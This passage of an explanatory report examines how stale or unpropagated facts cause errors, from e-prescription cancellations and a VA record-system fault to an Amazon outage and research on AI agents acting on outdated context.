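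A new prescription for 125 micrograms would not do this. The pharmacy would add it to her profile and then have two active digoxin prescriptions. Its software can't safely treat the newer one as a replacement for the older, because doctors sometimes prescribe two strengths of a tablet to be taken together. Mrs Hale could end up taking 375 micrograms a day, three times the dose her doctor intended.

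Removing the old copy therefore requires a separate message. The message needs to include the order's identifier, because "stop the digoxin" is ambiguous when the pharmacy has two digoxin prescriptions on file. The pharmacy also needs to acknowledge the message, because without a reply the sender can't tell whether the pharmacy removed the copy or the message got lost. The same applies to the clinic's AI agent if its memory store is meant to be a live copy. If the agent saved "250 micrograms" without the order's identifier, it couldn't match a cancellation to that entry.

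Some prescribers instead type the cancellation into a text field on a new prescription. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues searched 1.4 million prescriptions for such notes (*Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, 2018). These notes reach the pharmacy, but they work only if someone there reads them and finds the entry for the cancelled prescription.

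Even where CancelRx is running, a doctor can change a dose without sending a cancellation. Pitts, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambulatory Medication Change Workflows' Effect on Communication to Pharmacies*, tried five functions for recording a dose change in a test version of an EHR. With default settings, only "change" cancelled the old prescription in a single step at both the health system's own pharmacies and outside ones. Using "discontinue" and then writing a new prescription also worked. The effects of "reorder" and "adjust sig", which edits the directions for taking the drug, depended on the kind of pharmacy. "Taking differently" sent neither a cancellation nor a new prescription to either kind. A doctor who has just told Mrs Hale to halve her dose might reasonably choose any of the five.

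### What changed in Wisconsin

UW Health switched CancelRx on for all its prescribers at once in October 2017. Chui and colleagues used this launch for an interrupted time series, which involves measuring something at regular intervals before and after a change and looking for a shift in its level or trend. They measured weekly for a year before and a year after the launch, leaving out the first four weeks after it, when technical problems were likely. They counted a cancellation as successful if the pharmacy's software also showed the drug as stopped within 72 hours.

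Before the launch, 34% of cancellations succeeded, a rate that stayed fairly stable over the year. Afterwards the rate averaged 93%, with no sign of decline. Successful cancellations took about 12 hours on average before the launch and went through the same day after it. The 12-hour figure is approximate because the pharmacy's software recorded only dates.

The 34% may be too low. Before CancelRx, few pharmacy records contained the order identifier, so Chui and colleagues often had to match entries by the patient's gender, the drug, the clinic and the date. They acknowledge that they may have missed some successful cancellations. The study also covered only one health system, where pharmacists could read the clinic's EHR, which pharmacists elsewhere often cannot do. Still, it is hard to explain a jump of nearly 60 percentage points right after a stable year by anything other than CancelRx.

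Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*, ran a similar analysis on 49,129 stopped prescriptions for opioids, benzodiazepines and stimulants. They fitted this model:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Timeₜ + β₂Xₜ + β₃XₜTimeₜ + β₄Nₜ + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the percentage of cancellations that succeeded in week t, Xₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 after it, Nₜ is the number of prescriptions stopped that week, and eₜ is the error. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the launch, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in trend.

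The success rate jumped by an estimated 77.7 percentage points. This can't be a simple before-and-after difference, because the rate had already climbed to about 30% by the launch, and adding 77.7 would take it past 100%. UW Health had begun sending these prescriptions electronically, and a new Wisconsin law required prescribers to check a state register of controlled drugs, which both raised the rate before the launch. The data support a large and lasting improvement, but its exact size is uncertain.

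The drugs patients take home matter more than the pharmacy's computer records. In the health system that Pitts and colleagues studied in 2023, pharmacies sold 8.0% of stopped prescriptions before CancelRx was introduced and 1.4% afterward. The 8.0% rate before CancelRx also suggests that most old copies do no harm. In Wisconsin, about two-thirds of cancellations had failed to reach the pharmacy's computer in time. If the two systems were similar, most patients with an active old prescription never collected it, presumably because they knew to stop or had no refills left. The main safeguard was therefore the patient, and it failed for the woman who received two beta blockers.

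### When the software finds no match

For *CancelRx implementation* (Watterson, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a researcher watched pharmacists at three UW Health pharmacies in three-hour sessions. Three months after the launch, the researcher saw 59 discontinuations, 48 of which arrived through CancelRx. Pharmacists had to match four by hand.

They said this happened when a prescription was more than five years old or when the patient had transferred it to another pharmacy. The old prescriptions are less worrying because they were valid for only a year, so there was probably nothing left to cancel. A transferred prescription, however, may still be active at a pharmacy that never received the cancellation message. One medical assistant said the clinic can't see transfers that patients arrange. She finds out when she phones the first pharmacy, and can then cancel the prescription at the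 second.

The 7% of cancellations that still failed in the time series probably include both kinds, along with prescriptions that doctors had given or changed verbally. So the figure doesn't show how many stopped drugs patients could still have collected.

CancelRx also works only on electronic prescriptions. Pitts, Yang and colleagues (2022) counted 63,485 drugs that clinicians discontinued in one health system's EHR in one month. Clinicians had prescribed only 36.4% of them electronically. Another 40.9% were on the medication list because patients had reported them or staff had added them during medication reconciliation, so the EHR probably had no order of its own to cancel.

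### Cancelling too much

UW Health's pharmacists recalled receiving three to five cancellations a week before CancelRx. Afterwards they received 20 to 50. Many were for finished courses of antibiotics or prescriptions with no refills, and one pharmacist who got at least 15 a day said she would be happy if one of them was "real".

Pharmacists soon stopped looking closely at the electronic cancellations. Three months after the launch, they investigated 22 of the 48, and six months later they investigated 3 of 10. The software had already deactivated any prescription it could match, so this did not leave stopped drugs active. But a pharmacist who doesn't check the messages closely may miss a cancellation that the doctor did not intend.

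Doctors do sometimes cancel a prescription by mistake, which can happen when they tidy a medication list and remove an entry in order to renew it. The cancellation messages at UW Health gave no reason, and one pharmacist told the researcher that she opened the EHR each time to check whether the doctor had really stopped the drug. Staff also found mistaken cancellations very hard to reverse.

*The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety* (Pitts, Yang and Woodroof, 2022) reports that a pilot of CancelRx ended all sales of electronic prescriptions that clinicians had already stopped. But Patient Safety Solutions notes that in 10 of 49 cases where clinicians later reordered the drug, the cancellation may have been unintentional. A mistaken cancellation could leave Mrs Hale without digoxin. Including a reason in the message, such as "dose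 changed" or "allergic reaction", would help a pharmacist spot the error.

UW Health's managers considered switching CancelRx off. One feared that doctors would not notice and would keep assuming that pharmacies received their cancellations, so they would not tell the pharmacies any other way. Patients would then be at more risk than before CancelRx was launched.

### How widely clinics and pharmacies use it

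CancelRx works only if both the clinic and the pharmacy have switched it on, and for years few had. In January 2018, 20.1% of prescribers and 28.6% of pharmacies in Connecticut could use it, according to the Connecticut Office of Health Strategy (2019). By then Surescripts had removed the financial barrier for pharmacies, and a federal incentive programme for EHRs had added CancelRx to its criteria. Surescripts counted 3.8 million cancellations in 2018.

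In 2021, Surescripts reported substantial growth in CancelRx adoption, especially among pharmacies, but said that adoption among prescribers was still far from complete. Watterson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many health care organisations and pharmacies across the United States had adopted it. One organisation sent 11,187 cancellations in its first month of using CancelRx, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Electronic Medication Cancelations and Refills Save Time and Patients*.

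None of these figures measures how often pharmacies nationwide now receive a cancellation when a prescription is stopped. In the 2023 study by Pitts and colleagues, where the clinics and pharmacies belonged to the same health system and both had CancelRx, 85.9% of stopped electronic prescriptions produced a cancellation message.

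## Wrong medication data passed between two Veterans Affairs record systems

Unlike clinics without CancelRx, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, passed on prescription data automatically. Its new record system sent the data for the older one to use, but for almost two and a half years some of the data was wrong.

VA is replacing its older EHR, VistA, with a commercial one from Oracle Health. A hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched first, on 24 October 2020, and four more sites followed in 2022. Another 166 medical centres stayed on VistA. Veterans can go to any VA site, so doctors using one system needed to know what doctors using the other had prescribed. The main account of what went wrong is *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), an inspection by VA's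 internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

### How the older system checked a new prescription

Suppose Mrs Hale were a veteran who got her digoxin through the Spokane hospital and later saw a doctor at a VistA site.

1. The Spokane doctor orders digoxin. The new EHR sends the details to the Health Data Repository, a national database of drugs and allergies from all of VA's record systems. The details include the drug's identifier, a number that stands for that drug throughout VA.
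2. The repository stores the identifier under Mrs Hale's name.
3. The second doctor starts to prescribe clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can raise digoxin to poisonous levels.
4. VistA fetches the identifier from the repository, checks the antibiotic against her other drugs and her allergies, and warns the doctor.

The doctor sees only whether a warning appears, not the identifier. VA staff could open a read-only viewer that showed a patient's records from both systems, but the automatic check relied on the repository.

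### The error in mail-order prescriptions

About 80% of VA's outpatient drugs come from its mail-order service, a group of seven automated pharmacies. When the service processed two or more prescriptions together, an error in Oracle Health's code caused the repository to receive wrong identifiers for them, and different drugs ended up with the same number.

If Mrs Hale's digoxin was sent out with vitamin D tablets, for instance, both might have reached the repository under the vitamin's number. VistA would then have checked the antibiotic against vitamin D and given no warning. If the wrong number had belonged to a drug that interacts with the antibiotic, the doctor would have seen a warning about a drug Mrs Hale wasn't taking.

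The new EHR's own data stayed correct and patients received the right tablets, so neither the patient nor the Spokane doctor had reason to suspect a fault. The wrong identifiers had never been true, so they were not stale facts. Comparing them with the new EHR, the source of record, would still have shown that they were wrong.

On 31 March 2023, a doctor at a VistA site prescribed a drug for a patient who had previously been to one of the new sites. The software warned of an interaction with another drug, but staff at the VistA site knew the two drugs did not interact. Specialists traced the warning to the shared identifiers the same day, and by evening VA's leaders had a description of the fault and its cause. Oracle Health corrected the code on 7 April.

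VA needed only a week to fix the error, but it had gone unnoticed since October 2020. That may be partly because missing warnings are much harder to notice than false ones. Doctors can question a false warning when they see it, but a prescription looks safe to them if no warning appears.

### Why the stored data stayed wrong

The patch corrected the data that the new EHR sent from 7 April onwards, but not the entries already in the repository. VA had asked Oracle Health to send corrected data for those entries, but its pharmacy council reported on 29 November 2023 that it had withdrawn the request. Case (2024), in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, told Congress that the council expected the remaining incorrect entries to expire by early April 2024, because most VA prescriptions are valid for a year.

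Safety checks could still use expired entries, so VA also wrote a script that marked old entries as inactive without correcting them. The script applied only to entries more than 485 days old, about four months longer than a prescription is valid. Its first run, on 15 November 2023, therefore covered only entries from before the middle of July 2022. VA scheduled the last run for 5 August 2024, 16 months after the patch.

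Waiting made some sense because a prescription has an end date, and if the patient still needs the drug, the renewal creates a new entry with the right identifier. But the oldest entries expire first, so the wrong data lasted longest for the most recent prescriptions, which patients were most likely to still be taking. Waiting also wouldn't fix a wrong allergy entry, since an allergy has no end date and nobody renews it.

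An agent's memory store can need the same two repairs. If a faulty tool has been saving the wrong doses, fixing the tool won't correct the doses it has already saved, so those have to be corrected separately.

### What the patient counts mean

VA OIG gives several counts of patients, which measure different things.

| Patients | Who they were | What the count shows |
|---|---|---|
| About 120,000 | Patients of the new sites whose mail-order prescriptions had wrong identifiers in the repository | Wrong data |
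| About 67,000 | Those among the 120,000 who had also received care and prescriptions at VistA sites | Wrong data at sites that relied on the repository |
| About 250,000 | Everyone with a prescription or a recorded allergy at a new site | Possible exposure to any of the transmission faults |

The largest number is broad because VA could not determine whose data the other faults had affected. VA counted about 190,000 patients with a prescription and 126,000 with an allergy, then subtracted the 68,000 in both groups, which gives about 250,000. VA OIG's conclusion describes these as patients who had received care at a VistA site, but its detailed findings don't support that. In those findings, the number covers patients of the new sites, whether or not they ever went anywhere else.

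None of these figures counts injuries. At the end of 2023, VA did not know whether any of the 67,000 had come to harm.

### Stopped drugs that still looked active

While investigating the identifiers, VA staff found further faults in the data. Some prescriptions were missing from the repository and others appeared twice. Allergy warnings failed to appear, or appeared for the wrong drug. Prescriptions that had expired, or that a doctor at a new site had stopped, still looked active in VistA.

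VA's response to the inspection suggests a cause for the last of these. The specification for the link between the new EHR and the repository covered the dispensing of a drug but not later changes in its status, such as a doctor stopping it. Even if the programmers had followed the specification, VistA could have gone on showing a stopped drug as active. This was a propagation failure, and it produced stale facts in the strict sense, because the drug had been active when the entry arrived. Correcting the identifiers could not fix it. In September 2023, VA staff requested a redesign, which VA expected to release in February 2025.

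The new EHR also had trouble passing changes to its own pharmacy software. In May 2021, after the Spokane launch, a VA patient-safety team reported that the two had conflicting records of which prescriptions doctors had stopped. The team listed this among six high-risk pharmacy problems, but VA installed the system at four more sites before the updates meant to fix these problems. At one of those sites, in Columbus, Ohio, staff filed 566 pharmacy safety reports in the first 11 months, and 182 of them (32%) involved problems on the list. The local safety manager classed none of the 566 as major harm.

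Medication reconciliation introduced errors in Columbus. When nurses finished reviewing a patient's drugs, they pressed a button marked "complete", which made the drug order inactive without alerting the doctor. They cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients this way. Those drugs disappeared from the source of record, so even a perfect link to VistA would have passed on the mistake.

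### A patient without prednisone

In spring 2023, a patient of the Columbus site was about to enter a residential treatment programme at a VistA site. The patient had post-traumatic stress disorder and a brain injury that had left their adrenal glands making too little of the hormone cortisol. They took prednisone every day to replace it. Without enough cortisol, a person can faint, become confused or irritable, and eventually die.

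Four days before admission, a pharmacist at the VistA site reviewed medications with the patient, using the data that VistA could retrieve from Columbus. Those data did not include a prednisone prescription from about a month earlier. The patient's spouse, who helped with medications and with tasks that depended on memory, did not take part in the conversation.

On the day of admission, a nurse practitioner did a second reconciliation. The patient answered "I don't know" to some questions about the drugs. In VistA, prednisone looked like a treatment the patient had finished at least three months before, so the nurse practitioner did not order it. The software warned of a serious interaction involving another drug, but the warning was false, and the nurse practitioner overrode it.

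On the fifth day, the patient alternated between being withdrawn and angry, and told a nurse that they needed more prednisone. The nurse said it was not on their list. The patient explained that they had to take it for life, then began to feel faint and lay down, searching for the prescription on their phone. They found it but could not concentrate enough to read it, so they handed the phone to the nurse. It showed a current order for three 5-milligram tablets a day. An ambulance took the patient to an emergency room, where staff gave them prednisone. The patient returned to the programme that evening.

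VA OIG presents this case as an example of the wider faults in the data, not of the mail-order error. The older prednisone entry may have been accurate as history. It misled staff because the newer prescription was missing, so they saw nothing that would make them question the older one.

The second reconciliation was unlikely to catch what the first had missed, because both professionals relied on the same incomplete data and on a patient with memory problems. The read-only viewer would have shown the prescription, and the patient's spouse might have known about it.

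### Nobody tested what doctors saw

Oracle Health had tested the link between the systems, following a plan from the VA office in charge of the new EHR. The plan focused on whether data from the new EHR reached the repository. According to Case, no one checked that the data was accurate when users of the older system opened it.

A message can arrive on time and in the right format but contain the wrong number. To catch that error, a tester would have had to follow a prescription from the new EHR to a VistA screen. For example, the tester could have ordered digoxin for a fictitious patient in the new EHR, prescribed clarithromycin in VistA and checked whether the interaction warning appeared.

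Even that test would have passed if the tester had ordered only digoxin, because the error arose when the mail-order service processed several prescriptions together. One VA leader told the inspectors that veterans commonly take 10 to 20 drugs or more, so the service must often have processed several at once. The tester would also have needed to stop the digoxin in the new EHR and check VistA again to expose the missing status changes.

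Developers could make the same mistake with an agent. They may see in a log that the memory store saved Mrs Hale's new dose, but someone has to ask for a renewal and read the dose on the order to find out whether the agent uses it.

### Asking doctors to do the software's work

From 31 March 2023, VA told doctors at VistA sites to check new prescriptions by hand for any patient who had been to a new site. This took several steps and could involve looking up drugs in a reference database. A doctor who adds one drug to a list of 15 has to consider 15 possible interactions, as well as allergies and duplicates. Checking the 15 existing drugs against one another would mean reviewing 105 pairs.

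VA OIG judged that staff could not keep up these checks, which were slow and complicated and required constant vigilance from people already busy with clinical decisions. A doctor also had to know about the problem and realise that the patient had been to one of the five sites, and such patients were probably uncommon at most of the 166 centres. A leader in Columbus complained that "humans are protecting against EHR error" rather than the reverse. The inspectors did not measure how often doctors skipped the checks, so their conclusion is a judgement about workload, but it is plausible given how many steps the checks took.

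VA's leaders had not set up a way to check whether staff received or followed the instructions. VA later said that every site had acknowledged a June 2023 safety notice, which came with an optional software reminder for doctors. This repeated the flaw in the original testing, because VA confirmed that the notice had arrived but not that doctors were doing the checks. VA OIG kept its recommendation on this open.

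Patients could have helped, as the one in the residential programme did, but most did not know there was a problem. VA drafted a letter asking them to bring their medicines to appointments in the original containers. The letter mentioned "some issues" with how the systems communicated, but not the risk of harm. In late October 2023, a leader at the Columbus site told the inspectors that nobody there had acted on the plan, because they were unsure whether it was final.

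### After the inspection

VA accepted all nine recommendations. The status page for VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* lists them all as implemented, with closure dates from 7 November 2024 to 26 August 2025. The first one the inspectors closed, on 7 November, was the recommendation to notify patients. They closed the one on correcting the repository's data on 6 February 2025 and the one on reviewing patients for harm on 19 May 2025. The page gives no results from that review, so we can't tell from it how many patients the wrong data hurt.

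VA halted the rollout in April 2023, except at one site it shares with the Department of Defense, and resumed it in 2026. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November 2026 testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that VA installed the system at 13 sites in six months and plans 26 more in 2027, which would bring the total from 19 to 45. VA aims to finish in 2031, according to *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026). Until then, doctors using each system will keep treating patients whose prescriptions are recorded in the other.

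VA officials told GAO that four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets after the switch, but a survey of users was not yet complete. VA had not fully implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO has made about the project since 2020. Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reported that 32 of the inspector general's recommendations were also outstanding shortly before the restart. In a letter to VA that August, Congressman Baumgartner (2026) listed seven that were still open, including one on importing records from health-care providers outside VA.

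Doctors also have new reasons to distrust the software. The Spokesman-Review, a Spokane newspaper, reported in December 2025 that VA had told doctors and pharmacists in September to stop using a dose-checking tool because "users cannot verify which content is correct". VA's association of physicians and dentists wants the system independently reviewed for safety, and repaired at the sites that already have it, before VA installs it anywhere else (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*).

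## An outdated wiki at Amazon and the routes by which agents receive old facts

In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that one of its engineers had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. An internal wiki is a website that employees write and edit for one another, often to explain how to run the company's systems. The tool read the stale entry and gave the engineer a conclusion, whereas people in the hospital cases mostly read the stale entries themselves.

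Amazon's retail website and app had several outages in one week, which the company calls "separate, unrelated operational issues". In one, which involved AI-assisted tools, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance. It doesn't describe the wiki page, the tool's answer or what the engineer did next in its statement.

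### What the press reported

Amazon issued the statement to rebut press reports, which Roytburg (2026) summarised for Fortune in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. According to the Financial Times, four serious incidents hit the retail site in one week. One, on 5 March, lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing their accounts. An internal document for a meeting about the outages at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. Rogelberg (2026), also in Fortune, writes that Amazon's internal briefing described a "trend of incidents", which is hard to reconcile with "separate, unrelated".

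Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", saying its systems had allowed a user error to have a wider effect than it should have.

Amazon doesn't say which incident the old wiki contributed to, though Fortune's headline blames it for the website's crashes. The company gave a different explanation for the outage of 5 March, which a spokesperson said "was related to a software code deployment" (Insurance Journal, 2026). That six-hour outage and the wiki error may have been the same event, but none of these accounts establishes that.

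Amazon's two descriptions of the wiki incident can both be true if the bad advice led to the engineer's mistake and a missing safeguard let the mistake spread. But "unrelated to AI" understates the AI tool's role, since the error began with its advice.

The word "inferred" is also ambiguous. The page may have contained an instruction that used to be right, in which case the engineer acted on a stale fact. Or the tool may have drawn a conclusion that the page never supported. Updating the page would fix a stale instruction but might not prevent another bad inference.

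### What the engineer could see

The engineer could see the advice, but probably not how old its source was. A language model writes its answer when someone asks, usually in the present tense and in the same style whatever it has read, so an answer based on a page from 2019 can sound as confident as one based on a page from last week.

The page would have offered more clues to its age. Most wiki software records when someone last edited a page, and an old page may mention a retired product or a colleague who left years ago. A model that summarises the page tends to leave such details out. Copied text in hospital notes keeps its wording, so a reader can match it to the original, which is much harder with a paraphrase.

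Amazon doesn't say whether the tool linked to the wiki. With a link, the engineer could have compared the advice with the page, which would have exposed a bad inference. The date of the last edit would have helped less, since even a spelling correction changes it. To find out whether the instruction still held, the engineer would have had to check the system it described or ask the people who ran it.

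People also tend to ask a tool about things they don't already know, so it is hard for them to notice an outdated answer. The doctor who read "PE" in a patient's record, by contrast, could check by asking the patient.

### Six routes into an agent's context

An old document is only one way a stale fact can reach an agent. Most of the examples here come from Mrs Hale's clinic.

| Route | Example | How the fact's age gets lost |
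|---|---|---|
| Old document found by search | The clinic's 2021 guidance allows digoxin renewals without a blood test, but the clinic now requires one | The search returns a passage without the date at the top of the page |
| Saved memory | The agent saved the 250-microgram dose on 15 January | The agent retrieves the dose without the date |
| Earlier tool result | The agent looks up the dose at 9:00, the doctor changes it at 9:20, and the agent writes the order at 9:30 | Nothing marks the 9:00 result as out of date |
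| Summary of a long session | "Digoxin 250 micrograms, checked" | The summary omits the time of the check |
| Another agent's report | A booking agent reports at noon that Mrs Hale has a blood test on Friday, but she cancelled it at 11:00 | The report shows when the agent sent it, not when it read the calendar |
| Training data | A model trained on text up to 2025 answers that VA has paused its new record system, which VA began installing again in 2026 | The model has no dated source for what it learned |

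These routes can also combine. An agent might find the 2021 guidance by search, summarise it, save the summary and report it to a second agent. The rule would then appear in three new pieces of text, each with a recent date, much as the January dose appeared under a new date when a doctor copied it into the note of 9 March.

Relative dates make this worse. *It's High Time*, a 2025 survey of how models answer questions about time, describes agents failing to work out what phrases such as "last Tuesday" refer to. If the agent had saved "Mrs Hale starts the new dose tomorrow" on 2 March, "tomorrow" would refer to the wrong day when the agent read the note on any later date.

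Training data differs from the other routes because the old fact isn't in the context. Nobody can delete it or attach a date to it. The designers can only make sure that the agent looks up anything likely to have changed.

### The gap between checking and acting

An agent can look up a fact correctly and still act on stale information, because the fact can change before the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, an agent might read a patient's dose and then submit that dose after the doctor has changed it.

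Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in an existing set of test tasks involving banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. They kept the 66 ordinary tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged. Those tasks could fail if the information changed between the calls, but the researchers did not measure how often such failures happen in practice.

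The risk depends on how long the gap lasts. In the chat tasks, the average gap between two such calls was 1.7 seconds. Suppose an order changes at random about once every 30 days. The chance that it changes during a gap of length g is

1 − exp(−g / 30 days)

The chance that the dose changes within 1.7 seconds is less than one in a million. But if the agent prepares the renewal in the evening and a doctor approves it 12 hours later, the chance is about 1 in 60. Human approval is a sensible safeguard, but it allows more time for the dose to change unless someone looks it up again afterwards.

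Lilienthal and Hong shortened the gap to 0.07 seconds by combining the two calls into a single operation, so the model did not have to stop to read the first result. This works only when the agent doesn't need to think about that result. Other software can reject an update if the record has changed since the agent read it.

#### A booking that changed

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) give the clearest test of what agents do in this gap. They built a simulated workplace in which an agent had to book a clinic appointment that fitted the information in a user's email and calendar. The booking site showed the agent where a session would take place. When the agent next made a booking request, the software changed the location without announcing it.

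The researchers ran the same 16 bookings with three different confirmation screens, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The original session page stayed available throughout.

| What the confirmation screen added | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify the session, with a link to its page | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

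The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs that offered it without the location. In 13 bookings, the agent succeeded when the screen showed the location but failed with the reminder alone, and the reverse never happened. If the two screens worked equally well, each of those 13 results would be equally likely to favor either screen, and the chance of all 13 favoring the same one would be 2 × 0.5¹³, or about 0.00024.

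So the display made a difference, although the reason is less certain. The new location may have stood out because it contradicted the old one. Displaying it also saved the agent from returning to the session page, which mattered because each run was limited to 48 actions.

A second task gave a very different result. The agent had to approve insurance claims using this rule:

approved amount = min(claimed amount − deductible, current limit)

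The correct payment on a $900 claim with a $100 deductible is $800 if the policy limit is $1,000, but $600 if the limit drops to $600 after the agent has read the policy. Opus 5 approved the correct amount in all ten cases without help, because it requested the policy again each time. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, got one case right without help and nine when the approval screen showed the current policy.

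Opus 5 may have checked again because of how Kadu and colleagues worded the task. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no such phrase. If the wording made the difference, "renew her digoxin at the dose in force when you submit the order" would be safer than "renew her digoxin". The two tasks differed in other ways, and the researchers ran each case only once per screen, so the effect of the wording needs a direct test.

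#### A file that changed

Files can change in the same way. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an agent working on an online shop's code. The agent reads a settings file that sets the minimum order for free shipping at 100, and someone then lowers the minimum to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent wrongly answers that it doesn't qualify, because the old file contents are still in its context.

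To measure the problem, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions that an agent could answer from a set of files. They altered a fact in the files, waited for the agent to read it, and then restored the original. A correct answer had to match the restored files. Three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the files stayed the same. When the files changed, they got between 15 and 24 right. Those scores may be too high, because the questions came from a public set based on Wikipedia and the models could have known some answers already.

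An alert that a file had changed raised the scores to between 23 and 31. The records for one model, GLM 5.2, show why the alert did not help more. The model was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it read a file again after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. As in the clinic test, a warning was of little use when the agent carried on without checking.

Liu and colleagues' software, Concord, either replaces the old text in the agent's context or removes it and makes the agent reread the file. All three models got 40 out of 40 with Concord, but the version tested detects only edits made through one particular tool, so it would miss a change a colleague made in another program. It also does not update any summary or plan the agent has based on the old text. In Mrs Hale's case, it might correct the dose in a tool result while the agent's plan still read "order 250-microgram tablets".

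### Whether models allow for the time that has passed

A person usually knows roughly how long ago they checked something, but a model can't tell unless its context contains the times. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, a 2026 study, found that models misjudged even the length of their own work, overestimating how long multi-step tasks would take them by a factor of five to ten.

Giving a model the times solves only part of the problem. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models on conversations in which a rule about timing came up early and the user later asked about something else. In one example, a patient is due to arrive at 11:30 to have a tooth removed under sedation, and may drink clear fluids only until two hours before arriving. At 10:05 the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. The model Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, 35 minutes after the patient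 should have stopped drinking.

When the researchers asked the models directly how much time had passed or remained, 92.4% of the answers were correct. But the models noticed only 30.5% of the cases in which a user was breaking a rule. Opus 5 noticed 84.9%, and no other model reached 50%. Opus 5 also gave the most false warnings, in about 7% of the cases where the user was doing nothing wrong. Other models judged which replies counted as warnings, and a human checker agreed with them only moderately on the main set, so small differences between models mean little.

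In matched conversations, the models caught 36.1% of violations when every message carried a time, but 18.6% when they had only the current time and the time of the original event. As far as the paper's authors know, widely used chat products don't put a time on each message.

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a saved booking that goes out of date only because its date passes. A user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent saves notes about fasting and resting beforehand. On 5 June, the user asks how to plan the evening. The agent has a clock tool but no record of whether the check-up took place.

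The researchers ran many such conversations in Chinese with five models. Four of the models showed their reasoning, and in 342 of their 346 replies, the reasoning included the fact that the date had passed. Yet 116 of the 346 final answers still treated the appointment as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 111 of those 116, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none.

The error disappeared in all five models when the software explicitly stated that the appointment date had passed. In *Before You Continue*, by contrast, stating the elapsed time corrected fewer than half of the missed cases. The tasks and models differed, but one plausible reason is that the model still had to compare the elapsed time with the rule. It may be safer for software to make that comparison and tell the model "the time limit for drinking passed 35 minutes ago" than to give it only "it is 10:05".

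Su and colleagues also found that once the models accepted that the date had passed, about half of their replies contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing showed that the user had attended. Some of that wording was hedged, so the share of replies that assumed the user had attended is probably lower.

Opus 5's results show how far a sense of time can help. It caught most of the timing violations in *Before You Continue*, where careful reasoning was enough because the conversations contained the rule and usually the times. Without help, it got none of the 16 clinic bookings right. Nothing in its context could reveal that the clinic session had moved, so the passing of time could only give it a reason to check again.

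Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models repeat a lookup when people think they should. They wrote conversations in which an agent had already looked up something such as a share price or a published regulation, and the user asked a related question after a short, medium or long delay. Human judges decided whether the agent should repeat the lookup or answer from what it had. The researchers scored 18 models on how well their choices matched the judges' decisions in cases where the judges clearly agreed. Guessing would score 50%.

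The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps on the messages, and none scored above 65% with them. Most models looked things up more often when they had timestamps, but they did so even when people thought it unnecessary. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time made almost no difference, but training several small models on examples of people's choices improved them greatly. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may choose better.

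## A test of whether agents notice that a remembered fact has lapsed

In most of those tests, a clock or a changed file was the sign that a fact might be out of date. People also give such signs in conversation, often without meaning to. Suppose someone tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The question doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that keeps suggesting bike routes has missed an obvious sign that the person may have stopped cycling.

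In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit conflict" for a case where a later remark makes an earlier belief invalid without contradicting it. They wrote 400 such conflicts and tested nine language models and five existing memory systems on them. The best of these scored 55.2%.

### Direct and propagated conflicts

The definition has two conditions. The first is

mₙ ⊨ ¬vₒ(a), given K

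Here a is an attribute of the user, such as how they get to work, vₒ(a) is its value according to the old remark, mₙ is the new remark, and K is ordinary knowledge of the world. Together, the new remark and that knowledge imply that the old value no longer holds. The second condition is that neither the new remark nor any earlier one states this outright, with wording such as "I no longer" or "actually, I now".

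In a direct conflict, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new remark changes one attribute and thereby makes the old belief about another outdated, as when the broken leg ends the cycling commute.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* proposes a rule that a newer value replaces an older one with the same subject and relation. This rule could handle the move to Portland if the software recognised that both remarks are about where the user lives. It couldn't handle the broken leg, because "has a broken leg" and "cycles to work" are different relations.

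### How the test works

Language models wrote most of the material. One model invented a person and an old remark, starting from a list of 104 attributes that included bedtimes, pets and debts. Another wrote the new remark and was told not to use negation or mention the old subject. A third step rejected pairs that were implausible or too obvious, and at least one researcher then reviewed each remaining scenario.

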